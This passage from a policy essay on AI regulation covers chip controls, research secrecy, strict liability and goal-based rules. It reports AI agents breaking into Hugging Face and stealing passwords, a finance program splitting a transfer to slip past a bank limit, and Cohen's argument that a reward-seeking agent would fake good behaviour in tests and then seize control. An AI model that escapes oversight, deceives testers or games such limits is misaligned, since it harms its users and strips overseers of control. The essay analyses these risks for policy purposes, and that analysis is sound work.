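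A government that wanted a longer delay would have to stop open releases everywhere, including in countries where its licences don't apply, because one release would end containment. Nuclear controls are less vulnerable to a single transfer, because a country that gives a neighbour some of its plutonium has less left for itself and does not make plutonium available to everyone else.

### Counting chips instead

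The usual reply is that governments should count chips, because advanced models need them much as bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero doubt most nuclear comparisons but accept this one. Few countries can make chips powerful enough to train advanced models, and Klyman and Piliero say the United States and China account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI computing power. The comparison between chips and fissile material also appears in much of the academic work that the peace researcher Sophia Hatz surveys in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She reports Sastry and colleagues' argument that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain.

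In one respect, chips are easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate objects, like fuel assemblies, so an inspector's count should match the declared number exactly. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 9,990, measurement error cannot explain the difference.

A regulator could try to set a significant quantity for AI chips. Training the 400-billion-parameter model in one year would take about 3,600 Nvidia A100 chips running at their rated speed. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. If that amount halved every eight months, then two years later about 450 of the same chips would be enough to train an equally capable model in one year. The significant quantity of plutonium does not shrink like this, because better algorithms do not reduce the amount a bomb needs.

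Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. An A100 chip can have 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten could just hold the 800 gigabytes of weights, and a few more would leave room for the model to work. Someone with stolen or downloaded weights could rent that many by the hour. Counting chips would therefore help officials identify who could build a leading model, but it would reveal very little about who could use a copy. It would still limit the scale of misuse, since running thousands of copies at once would take tens of thousands of chips.

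Suspicious uses of AI are also hard to tell from ordinary ones. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. Klyman and Piliero call these two steps unique to bomb-making, and they note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries designed to prevent proliferation. AI has no equivalent step, because the same chips can be used to forecast the weather or train a model, and the same model can help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent.

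An inspector could therefore find every chip in place and still miss a company's undeclared training run in a declared data centre. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent "misuse", and gives the example of an operator who secretly puts uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium. To detect an undeclared training run, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were, and companies would have understandable worries about their trade secrets.

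This problem may be manageable for the largest training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for months. Hatz describes a 2023 study in which Mauricio Baker compared AI with nuclear arms control. Baker argued that checking compliance might become no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments focus on things like chips and develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison with uranium. They note that chips emit no radiation, which makes hidden ones harder to find, and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

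Counting chips therefore makes sense as long as dangerous abilities take thousands of chips to create and no developer has published a model with those abilities. Chip controls also have to work, and Klyman and Piliero accuse Nvidia of repeatedly getting around American export restrictions.

### Keeping the methods secret

Since better methods reduce the number of chips needed, some people want to control the methods too. Physicists tried this before governments did. In 1940 Leo Szilard and his colleagues began withholding papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. The most important paper was probably one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

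Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covers how to make atomic weapons and the material for them. Information in this category is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher discovers it without government money. A 1954 revision added weapon design to the category, gave industry more access and encouraged officials to release what they safely could.

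*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether the United States could treat AI research in the same way. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, so their doubts about secrecy deserve some weight. They see the First Amendment's protection of free speech as the main obstacle. No Supreme Court decision settles how the amendment applies to software, so their answers are predictions.

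Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. They rely mainly on a 1990s case in which a researcher, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. As Mark and Scher read the case, the courts protected the version of the program that people read and discuss, but the appeals court did not extend this protection to the version that only instructs a machine. Weights resemble the machine version, since engineers do not explain ideas to each other by listing billions of parameters. Training algorithms are more like the version people read. People write them in readable programming languages, teach them and argue about them, so the First Amendment probably protects them.

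The First Amendment protects research papers even more clearly. A law that forbade researchers to publish would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and courts presume such bans unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, which concerned secret documents about the Vietnam War, the test was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country.

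Only one court has directly considered whether information can be born secret. In 1979 a federal judge blocked The Progressive magazine from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then published a letter on the same subject, and the government dropped the case before any higher court could rule. The order failed to keep the information secret, and the legal question is still open.

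Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, which would make the Pentagon Papers test hard to meet. The government can now cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a concrete example. But it would still have to show that publishing a particular training method would surely and immediately cause irreparable damage, and a break-in by one company's agents is poor evidence for that.

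Requiring a licence to release a model would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a milder, administrative restraint. The requirement could survive if the law set clear standards, officials decided promptly, developers could appeal to a court and the government had to justify each refusal. A licence that depended on whether a model would write instructions for a weapon might face a stricter test, because it would regulate speech based on its content. The government could still cite a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let it ban training for designated terrorist groups without proving that the groups planned an imminent attack.

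Mark and Scher think that argument would work better for biological weapons than for loss of control, because some judges may find loss of control too abstract. This gives the hazard-based framing an advantage in court, since a government lawyer can describe what a pathogen does without having to establish what goals a model has.

If these predictions are right, the law would leave the government most free to control weights and least free to control the research that makes chip limits obsolete. In the nuclear case, secrecy was also not the only barrier, because someone who learned how to build a bomb still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. A better AI training method still requires chips, but fewer than before, and anyone who learns it can email it to others.

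A secrecy office would also struggle to keep its rules up to date. By Mark and Scher's count, an important federal rule normally goes through up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to another 90 days of review. That could take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule, and an open model might catch up with a closed one in the meantime. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure, which would make the office faster but give the public less chance to object to secrecy.

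### What the nuclear comparison can still teach

Hatz found 43 works that study nuclear history or policy in order to draw lessons for AI, and she sorts them into four problem areas:

- How governments first deal with a transformative technology. These works mostly study the 1930s and 1940s, when scientists and officials argued over secrecy and international control.
- International security. One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence, suggesting that countries could deter a rival's bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects.
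- International institutions and agreements, including the popular idea of an IAEA for AI.
- Safety rules within a country, such as inspections, incident reports and proof that risks are below a set limit.

Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, experts disagree about the risks, and AI changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it gives people precise concepts for discussing strategy, helps them recognize policies that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It can do this even if AI and nuclear technology aren't closely alike, and people can also learn from the differences.

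This defence is partly right, but if similarities and differences both count as lessons, a comparison with almost anything would succeed. Hatz also chose works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and made recommendations about AI, so it is unsurprising that those works found some. A better test is whether the nuclear case changes what a policymaker would otherwise do.

The warnings pass this test best. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Countries that now propose to limit who may buy advanced chips, while keeping many for themselves, should expect the same reaction. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan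 Project's security, and argues that an AI developer should therefore not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a long lead over its rivals.

The concepts used to control materials are useful too, provided that people apply them carefully enough to notice where they stop working. For example, a single copy of an AI model is enough to count as a "significant quantity". The concept does give a usable number for chips, but that number is falling, and people who rely on it need to work out how fast.

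Past ambitious proposals are a weaker argument for international control of AI. Niels Bohr and others persuaded leaders to consider international control of atomic energy, so governments do sometimes discuss ideas that had seemed impossible. But the Baruch Plan failed even though nearly everyone believed the danger was real after the destruction of two cities. There is no comparable consensus about AI, so this history gives more reason to doubt a similar plan than to expect it to succeed.

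Klyman and Piliero object mainly to copying nuclear controls, and on that point they have the stronger argument. An agency modelled on the IAEA could count chips, but it could not track copied weights. They recommend limiting what countries do with AI instead of trying to prevent its spread. Their examples include the 2015 American–Chinese pledge not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and an agreement that required American and Soviet ships to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could similarly notify each other before large training runs. Such agreements are sensible between governments, but they do not bind a criminal who has downloaded a model.

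The two writers themselves draw on nuclear history when they call for rivals to share AI safety technology. They write that the United States shared with the Soviet Union a type of coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A study by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz also reviews, suggests that this kind of sharing will be difficult, because transferring complex safety technology requires close cooperation and a lot of trust. An AI version of the lock would also have to keep working after somebody copied and retrained the model's weights.

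## Who pays when harm occurs

Licences and security measures will sometimes fail, and somebody then has to pay for the harm. In most American accident cases, the victim can recover money only by proving negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim still has to prove what caused the harm but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

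Courts usually take a narrow view of reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, imagines running someone over in his SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. He expects similar treatment for AI developers. If a company did all the standard safety work before releasing a model, and a criminal then got past the safeguards and used it for a massive scam, the company would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

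### From a burst reservoir to dynamite

The modern doctrine goes back to an English case, Rylands v Fletcher. John Rylands built a reservoir on his land, and the water burst through an abandoned mine shaft and ruined Thomas Fletcher's nearby coal mines. Rylands was not at fault, but in 1868 the House of Lords held him liable. The English rule applies to someone who uses his land in a "non-natural" way and brings onto it something that would be dangerous if it escaped. Steven Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains that courts interpret "non-natural" use mainly as use that creates an unusually high risk.

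In the United States, the standard example of strict liability is blasting. A crew can choose the right charge and clear the area, and a rock may still go through somebody's roof. The crew has to pay for the roof however careful it was.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises judge-made law in works called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. The first Restatement of Torts, published in 1938, called an activity "ultrahazardous" if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that the utmost care could not eliminate, and if it was not "a matter of common usage", as the Oregon case *Koos v. Roth* quotes it. The second, in 1977, changed the term to "abnormally dangerous" and gave courts six factors to weigh. The third, in 2010, went back to two conditions: the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk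 of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

### Applying the factors to a frontier model

The table applies the six factors from 1977 to three things a developer does. "For" means the factor favours strict liability, and "either way" means courts could reasonably disagree.

| Factor | Training | Testing | Releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) High risk of some harm to people or property | Against, if the model has no tools or outside access | Either way, and strongest for tests of hacking | Either way, since much of the harm is not physical |
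| (b) Any harm is likely to be great | Either way | Either way | Either way |
| (c) Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk | Either way | Either way | For, since users keep getting past safeguards |
| (d) Not in common usage | For | For, if the court looks only at frontier models | Either way |
| (e) Unsuitable place | Against | Either way | Little use, since the model goes everywhere |
| (f) Danger outweighs value to the community | Against | Either way | Either way, depending on the model |

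Under factor (c), oddly, a victim suing over a test has a weaker argument for strict liability the more careless the developer was. If better isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, reasonable care could have removed much of the risk, and the case looks like ordinary negligence. The argument for strict liability is stronger if nobody knows how to make the test safe. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Renee Henson, 2024) relies on developers' own admission that they don't know what their technology can do, for good or ill.

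Factor (e) fits physical places best, since blasting in a desert is safer than blasting in a city. For a test, the nearest equivalent to a place is the network, so a hacking test on computers that can reach the internet is rather like blasting in a city.

Factor (f) helps developers, because AI has many valuable uses. But *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) points out that the value of an activity is no longer a direct factor in the third Restatement. A developer would therefore prefer a court that still uses the second Restatement.

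Common usage is the hardest factor to predict. Weil thinks that training and deploying frontier models are "clearly not activities of common usage", because they take enormous computing resources. The analogy with blasting supports his view, since many public works depend on explosives but comparatively few people handle them. He expects the main dispute to be about the size of the risk.

The developer's lawyers could argue that its activity is common in the way that gas pipelines are. Under the third Restatement, an activity is common if a large fraction of the community does it, or if it is pervasive in the community, even when only one company does it. A gas company's pipes can count as common because they run under every street. Similarly, millions of people now use AI models at work and at home. Courts have been generous to defendants on this point. According to Shavell, they have found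 it common to operate a dam, transport hazardous substances and display fireworks, though other courts have decided the opposite for some activities, such as spraying pesticides.

The outcome may depend on how the court describes the activity. "Offering software to the public" is common, but only a handful of organisations engage in "testing the hacking skills of a frontier model with its filters off". Weil also limits his claim to current technology. As training gets cheaper, more companies will do it, and developers could escape strict liability because the activity has become common, even though the danger would be more widespread.

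Shavell thinks this is a good reason to abolish the common-usage condition. He found no other country that limits strict liability in this way, and argues that advisers to the first Restatement invented the condition rather than drawing it from earlier cases. His criticism is persuasive, because an activity does not become safer for bystanders when more people take it up. But a court deciding an AI case next year would probably still apply the condition.

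### A test worth $6 million

Suppose a developer wants to test how well a new model can break into industrial control systems. The results are worth $6 million to the developer. Even if it takes every precaution a court would call reasonable, there is a 1 percent chance that the model gets out and does $1 billion of damage to other people's property. The expected loss to outsiders is 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million.

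Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing if the model gets out, so it expects to gain $6 million and runs the test. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $10 million in damages, so it cancels the test. Cancelling is better overall because the test would leave the developer and the outsiders a combined $4 million worse off on average.

Strict liability could also make the test safer instead of stopping it. If a separate site with no network connection cost $2 million more and cut the chance of a breakout to 0.1 percent, the expected loss would fall to $1 million. The developer would be left with $3 million (6 − 2 − 1) and would use the site. Under negligence, a victim might persuade a court that the developer should have used the site, but would first have to find out that the option existed and prove that it was worth the cost. Shavell makes the same point about a construction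 firm that keeps an old crane because it knows how hard it would be to prove that it needed a new one.

The example depends on several assumptions:

- The developer can pay. If it had only $500 million, the most it could lose on average would be 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million, and it would run the original test even under strict liability. It needs at least $600 million, in assets or insurance, before the threat of paying outweighs the $6 million gain.
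- Victims can find out whose model did the damage and prove it, and courts award them the full loss.
- A court applying negligence would judge how the developer ran the test, not whether it should have run one at all.
- Nobody except the developer benefits from the test.
- The developer goes by averages and is not unusually afraid of a rare, very large bill.

### The case for making developers pay

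In July 2026, Keith Porcaro argued for strict liability based on AI companies' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that their safeguards are imperfect. He concludes that some risk to digital infrastructure will remain however careful the companies are, as it does with blasting. If courts called the activity ultrahazardous, judges and juries would not have to work out from the latest research what reasonable care requires. He adds that stiff financial penalties might do more than voluntary meetings to produce better safeguards.

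Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full damages from either. This is the weakest part of his proposal, because a small business that rents a model to answer its email can't inspect the model but could have to pay all the damages if the host went bankrupt.

He concedes that the argument is no "slam-dunk" in court, because the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and damage to property, not stolen data or lost money. That limit would exclude most of the known harm from the July break-in, as well as the $9,000 that the household-finance program locked up. He thinks courts might extend the doctrine, particularly where a cyberattack does physical damage, and that state legislatures could act without waiting for them.

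The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the nonprofit also published in July, declares the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, so no court would have to decide whether AI is in common usage. A developer would be strictly liable if its models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured or sickened at least 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Ordinary law would apply to lesser harms.

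Unlike Porcaro's proposal, the bill would exempt independent users and businesses that build on a model, though victims could still sue them under other laws. It would also void contracts that make customers cover the developer's liability. A developer could not defend itself by claiming that the model acted autonomously or had its own intentions.

Weil considers the case in which the developer cannot pay. If an AI system killed a million people, the compensation would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. A company that already stands to lose everything has no further financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could be.

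His remedy is to make developers pay for near misses through punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's actual loss. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, struggles to find volunteers and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. If the system's behaviour shows that its developer had also risked an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

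How much courts can charge developers before a catastrophe depends on how often near misses occur. Suppose insurers can cover at most $10 billion, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could add $10 billion to the damages for each one and collect the full $1 trillion in advance. With only 10 near misses, they would collect $100 billion, a tenth of the harm.

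Weil admits that punitive damages work badly when warnings are rare, and that courts don't yet have good methods for estimating the size of the risk. He also warns that a system with more awareness of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. His proposal is therefore weakest in the case that most worries supporters of the agency-based framing. If there were strong reasons to think near misses were unlikely, Weil would consider requiring official approval, as the United States does for medicines.

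### Lost benefits and dishonest users

Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence as the main rule. His strongest objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm from its models but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose the test worth $6 million to the developer would also save other companies $5 million by revealing weaknesses they could repair. The total benefit of $11 million would exceed the expected $10 million loss, but a strictly liable developer still wouldn't run the test because it would receive only $6 million of that benefit.

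Strict liability could also deprive people of useful chatbot answers. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer about medicine doses to harm themselves, it would train the chatbot to refuse such questions far too often, even when people had good reasons to ask. Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise whatever benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help here, because the developer would receive it whether or not the chatbot answered.

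This objection is convincing against strict liability for every harm that involves AI, but much less so against a rule limited to catastrophes, because a chatbot's answers about painkillers are very unlikely to kill 100 people.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that developers should always pay for what users do. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a crypto wallet and steal the money. Hardly any court would make the developer pay just because its model taught the thief to program. Developers also can't easily insure against misuses they can't foresee. But Ramakrishnan thinks developers should sometimes pay for misuse, and the developer in his example would get less sympathy if the model had carried out the theft itself.

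Liability may also discourage developers from investigating dangers and disclosing them. Weil's proposed punitive damages could make this worse, because a developer pays nothing for a near miss that stays secret. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or independent experts need the power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

An older compromise, proposed in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016), would reward developers for submitting to such checks. A new agency would certify AI systems. Companies behind certified systems would have limited liability, while those behind uncertified ones would face strict liability. The incentive is good, but if the agency's tests missed a danger, victims would lose part of their protection because of a certificate that meant little.

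### How reactor operators share the bill

In the 1950s, the nuclear industry faced potential losses that it could not insure. Utilities largely refused to build commercial reactors without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to the end of 2065. The owner of a commercial reactor assumes all liability for nuclear damage to the public and must waive most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, the law caps what the industry must pay.

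The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the money builds up in layers:

- Each site carries $500 million of private insurance.
- If the damage is greater, every large reactor in the country contributes an equal share, up to about $158 million each. With 95 reactors in the pool, this layer holds about $15 billion.
- A surcharge of 5 percent on the second layer can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.
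- Congress decides whether to pay for anything beyond that, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

If an accident did $2 billion of damage, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million. The operators of 95 reactors would split the remaining $1.5 billion, paying about $15.8 million per reactor. An operator in Arizona would therefore help pay for an accident in Pennsylvania, which gives it a reason to care about safety there.

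No American accident has reached the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Victims might also wait for their money, because owners pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor and would need more than six years to contribute their full share. Critics call the cap a subsidy, since reactor owners don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

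An AI version could copy the compulsory insurance, the single responsible party and the shared pool, but it would have far fewer members. If eight developers had to supply a second layer of $15 billion, each would owe nearly $1.9 billion, which only some could afford. Developers would also be paying for their direct competitors' mistakes, though this might encourage them to share safety research.

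Insurers would have to define what they were covering, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A radioactive release comes from a known site, but a hospital whose records disappear may not know whether a person or an AI model broke in. American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them. If they excluded AI incidents because a similar pool covered those, the hospital's insurer might blame an AI while the pool blamed a human thief, and the hospital might get nothing from either.

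Weil would not copy the nuclear liability cap for AI. He argues that a cap makes sense only where the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, as with reactors, which regulators already know how to make safe. Regulators have no such rules for frontier AI, so the threat of liability has to do more to prevent harm. A simpler reason to refuse a cap is that AI companies are already building frontier models without one, whereas Congress offered the nuclear cap because utilities would not build reactors without it.

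### Tigers, dogs and models

Animals pursue goals, unlike dynamite and reactors, and courts have long had to decide who pays when an animal hurts someone. A tiger that wants to leave its cage may try the door and then look for a gap in the fence. If it escapes and bites someone, its keeper is strictly liable, even if the fence was good and the tiger had been gentle for ten years. American courts base this liability on the kind of animal, so the victim does not have to prove what this particular tiger wanted. Tigers qualify because they are not generally domesticated and are likely to injure someone if unrestrained.

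The keeper of a pet is usually strictly liable only after learning, or having reason to know, that this particular animal is unusually dangerous. If a friendly spaniel bites a postman for the first time, he normally has to prove that its owner was negligent. The next victim has an easier case, because the owner now knows about the first bite. (Many states have changed this rule by statute and make dog owners pay from the first bite.)

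Lawmakers could base strict liability for AI models on the kind of model, its known tendencies, or both. The first rule would make a developer liable for any model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, however well it had behaved. The second would cover a less capable model once its developer had seen it break out of tests or deceive its operators. Neither rule would require a court to decide whether the model really has goals.

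Under the second rule, a developer might avoid liability by not looking for dangerous behaviour in its model. This problem matters more for AI than for dogs, because neighbours can see a dog snap at people in the street, but often only the developer sees how a model behaves in tests. Courts could reduce the problem by holding developers responsible for what they had reason to know, including what competent testing would have revealed.

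Copying, on the other hand, makes the second rule stronger, because every copy of a model has the same weights, whereas you can learn little about other spaniels from one spaniel's bite. If one copy breaks into a company, every developer or customer running another copy with similar tools and instructions has been warned that theirs might do the same. It is less clear how much that warning applies to the next version of the model, which may behave differently.

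### Agents without intentions

The animal rules don't depend on intent, but some laws do. An American politician who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot falsely accuses a senator of crimes, its developer could argue that nobody meets this test because the chatbot had no state of mind.

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) want to close this gap in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They compare an AI program to a legal agent, someone who acts on another person's behalf. Where a law requires intent, they would presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They would then hold the people and companies behind it to an objective standard, such as reasonable care in designing, training and using it. In the senator's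 case, the court would examine whether the developer had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of false accusations.

Ayres and Balkin argue that courts demand proof of a guilty mind partly to protect human freedom. A journalist who fears a lawsuit over an honest mistake may not publish a true and important story. A program has no such fear, but the company that owns it may, and could train its chatbot to refuse all questions about politicians. A standard of reasonable care reduces this danger, which is one reason they would generally limit strict liability for AI to cases where a human doing the same work would already face it.

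Ayres and Balkin limited their claim about intentions to the programs that existed in 2024. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts should sometimes treat an AI system's actions as intentional, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in pursuing goals. The two approaches differ little in practice, because Ayres and Balkin would presume the intention anyway and both approaches hold people responsible.

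The question of who pays is harder when the victim cannot find anyone to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who warns that AI agents sometimes act with "no identifiable human" responsible. For example, an anonymous person might download a model, set it running and disappear. Under the Future of Life Institute bill, a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Victims of such a catastrophe could therefore sue the developer, but someone who lost a smaller sum would still have nobody to sue.

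The bank customer is in a better position because she knows who sold her the finance program. If a human adviser had split her transfer into smaller payments to get around her bank's limit, his firm would be held responsible. Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a person with software should not reduce the care a company owes its customers. On their view, the seller could not avoid responsibility for the cost of recovering her $9,000 by arguing that the program devised the plan itself.

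## Writing rules that take account of goals

Liability law can make the seller of the finance program pay after the program has locked up a customer's money. Lawmakers who accept that goals add danger may want rules that apply before any harm occurs and depend on how much a system plans and acts on its own. The strictest proposal would ban companies from building the systems most capable of planning.

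### Banning long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues made that proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). Their co-authors include Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. They want to stop developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", meaning algorithms designed to make plans and prefer the one that best serves a given goal over a long period. The main examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a system for good results and the system learns to choose actions that bring more reward. For instance, a company could reward an agent for the profit it makes on an online shop.

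Such an agent does best if its reward stays as high as possible for as long as possible. The people running it can withhold the reward, which gives the agent a reason to shut them out if it ever gets a good opportunity. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained in a 2024 interview with Jakub Kraus that his argument covers only agents that meet certain conditions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming theories about how the world works.
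- It gathers information whenever the information is worth the cost.
- It does not rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward could bring it a high reward.
- Experimenting with that source does not cost it much.
- Some course of action open to it would succeed in taking control.

Cohen thinks a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably take control. It would then keep using resources to make interruptions less likely, because the chance of one never falls to zero, and human extinction would be a likely side effect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face evidently did not meet the last condition, since the company cut them off.

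Cohen and his co-authors want a ban instead of a permit because they don't trust the tests that a permit would depend on. An agent capable of escaping might recognise a test and behave well until its developer released it. Even if researchers spent years showing that a trick exposes dangerous agents, it would still fail on the first agent clever enough to recognise it. Cohen and his co-authors therefore also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production, so that officials would find out about a banned agent before anyone finished building it.

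The ban still needs a way to tell which planners are "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need to escape human control and estimating the resources needed to train one, with FLOP as a crude proxy. So even a ban based on goals would rely on the same measures as hazard-based rules and share their faults. Cohen admitted that the ban would catch some harmless agents, but argued that it is too risky to wait until researchers can define the dangerous ones more precisely.

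His definition also depends on what the designers were trying to make. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, because he expects them to act no more capably than the people they copy. But developers train chatbots to imitate human text and then add reinforcement learning. In 2024 Cohen classified such chatbots as reinforcement learners, though not very strong ones. A regulator would have to decide how much reinforcement learning turns an imitator into a planner. A law that defined "long-term" in months would also have missed the agents in the July incident, which worked over hours and days.

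### Drawing the line at full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) would limit AI agents according to how much control people give up to them. Its four authors worked at Hugging Face, which AI agents attacked 17 months later. The paper describes five levels of agent. At the first, the model produces text that doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between set paths. At the third, it picks tools and decides how to use them, and at the fourth, it decides when to carry on. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

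One of their examples is very close to the finance program. They warn that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it, and report that technology companies had for this reason held back agents that make purchases on their own. But the finance program locked up $9,000 without writing any code. It only chose from the transfers its developer had provided and kept going when one failed. That puts it at the fourth level, so a ban on the fifth would not have helped the customer.

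The top level is also hard to define. The paper's table puts any system that creates and runs new code there, which would include many ordinary programming assistants. Its main text more narrowly describes code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that wording, an assistant that runs its code in a sealed-off part of a computer is legal as long as the code stays there. Officials might therefore not discover that a system was fully autonomous until it had broken out.

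Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the risks to people rise with a system's autonomy. They reviewed research and product claims and reasoned about the effect on values such as privacy and safety, rather than counting accidents at each level of autonomy. The conclusion is plausible, but a regulator cannot use it to work out how much safer the fourth level is than the fifth. Their argument is strongest where one mistake could be catastrophic. They cite a false alarm in which American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people found the error by comparing different warning systems.

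A government could also let companies build agents but insist on knowing which ones are running. An article in Tech Policy Press supports a proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and others to give agents IDs before deployment, and argues that monitoring should come before special rules on how to build agents. IDs might have helped in July, when Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken in. But they would be most useful for agents that follow the rules, because an agent that steals passwords could presumably hide its ID.

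### Building capable systems without goals

If goals are the problem, developers could try to build AI without them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting on it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A doctor could ask how likely a drug is to cure a patient, and the system would give an estimate and the reasons for it, but it would have no goal that depended on whether anyone took the drug.

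Predictions can affect what they predict, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. A system that learned to exploit this would have a hidden way of steering events. Bengio and colleagues would guard against this by asking the system to predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. They also expect the system to get safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best answer and more computing power brings it closer to that answer. Their paper is a research plan, so these are predictions about a system that had not yet been built.

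Users may supply goals to an AI that has none. Suppose the household-finance program has no goal, but a customer's nephew connects a Scientist AI to her bank account with a few lines of code. For each possible transfer plan, the code gets the Scientist AI's estimate of the plan's chance of going through, then carries out the plan with the highest estimate. The Scientist AI correctly estimates 63 percent for the afternoon and 81 percent for 3 a.m., so the code moves her savings at 3 a.m. Together, the code and the Scientist AI avoid her as reliably as the original program did, even though neither has a goal of its own.

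Bengio and colleagues recognise that some operators will build agents whatever the risk, to make money or to do harm. They would therefore also use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely each action is to cause harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, an agent that takes 10,000 independent actions just under it has about a 63 percent chance of causing harm at least once. The finance program similarly got past the bank's limit on single transfers by splitting the sum. A guardrail therefore has to judge whole plans as well as single steps, and a law requiring guardrails would work only on operators willing to obey it.

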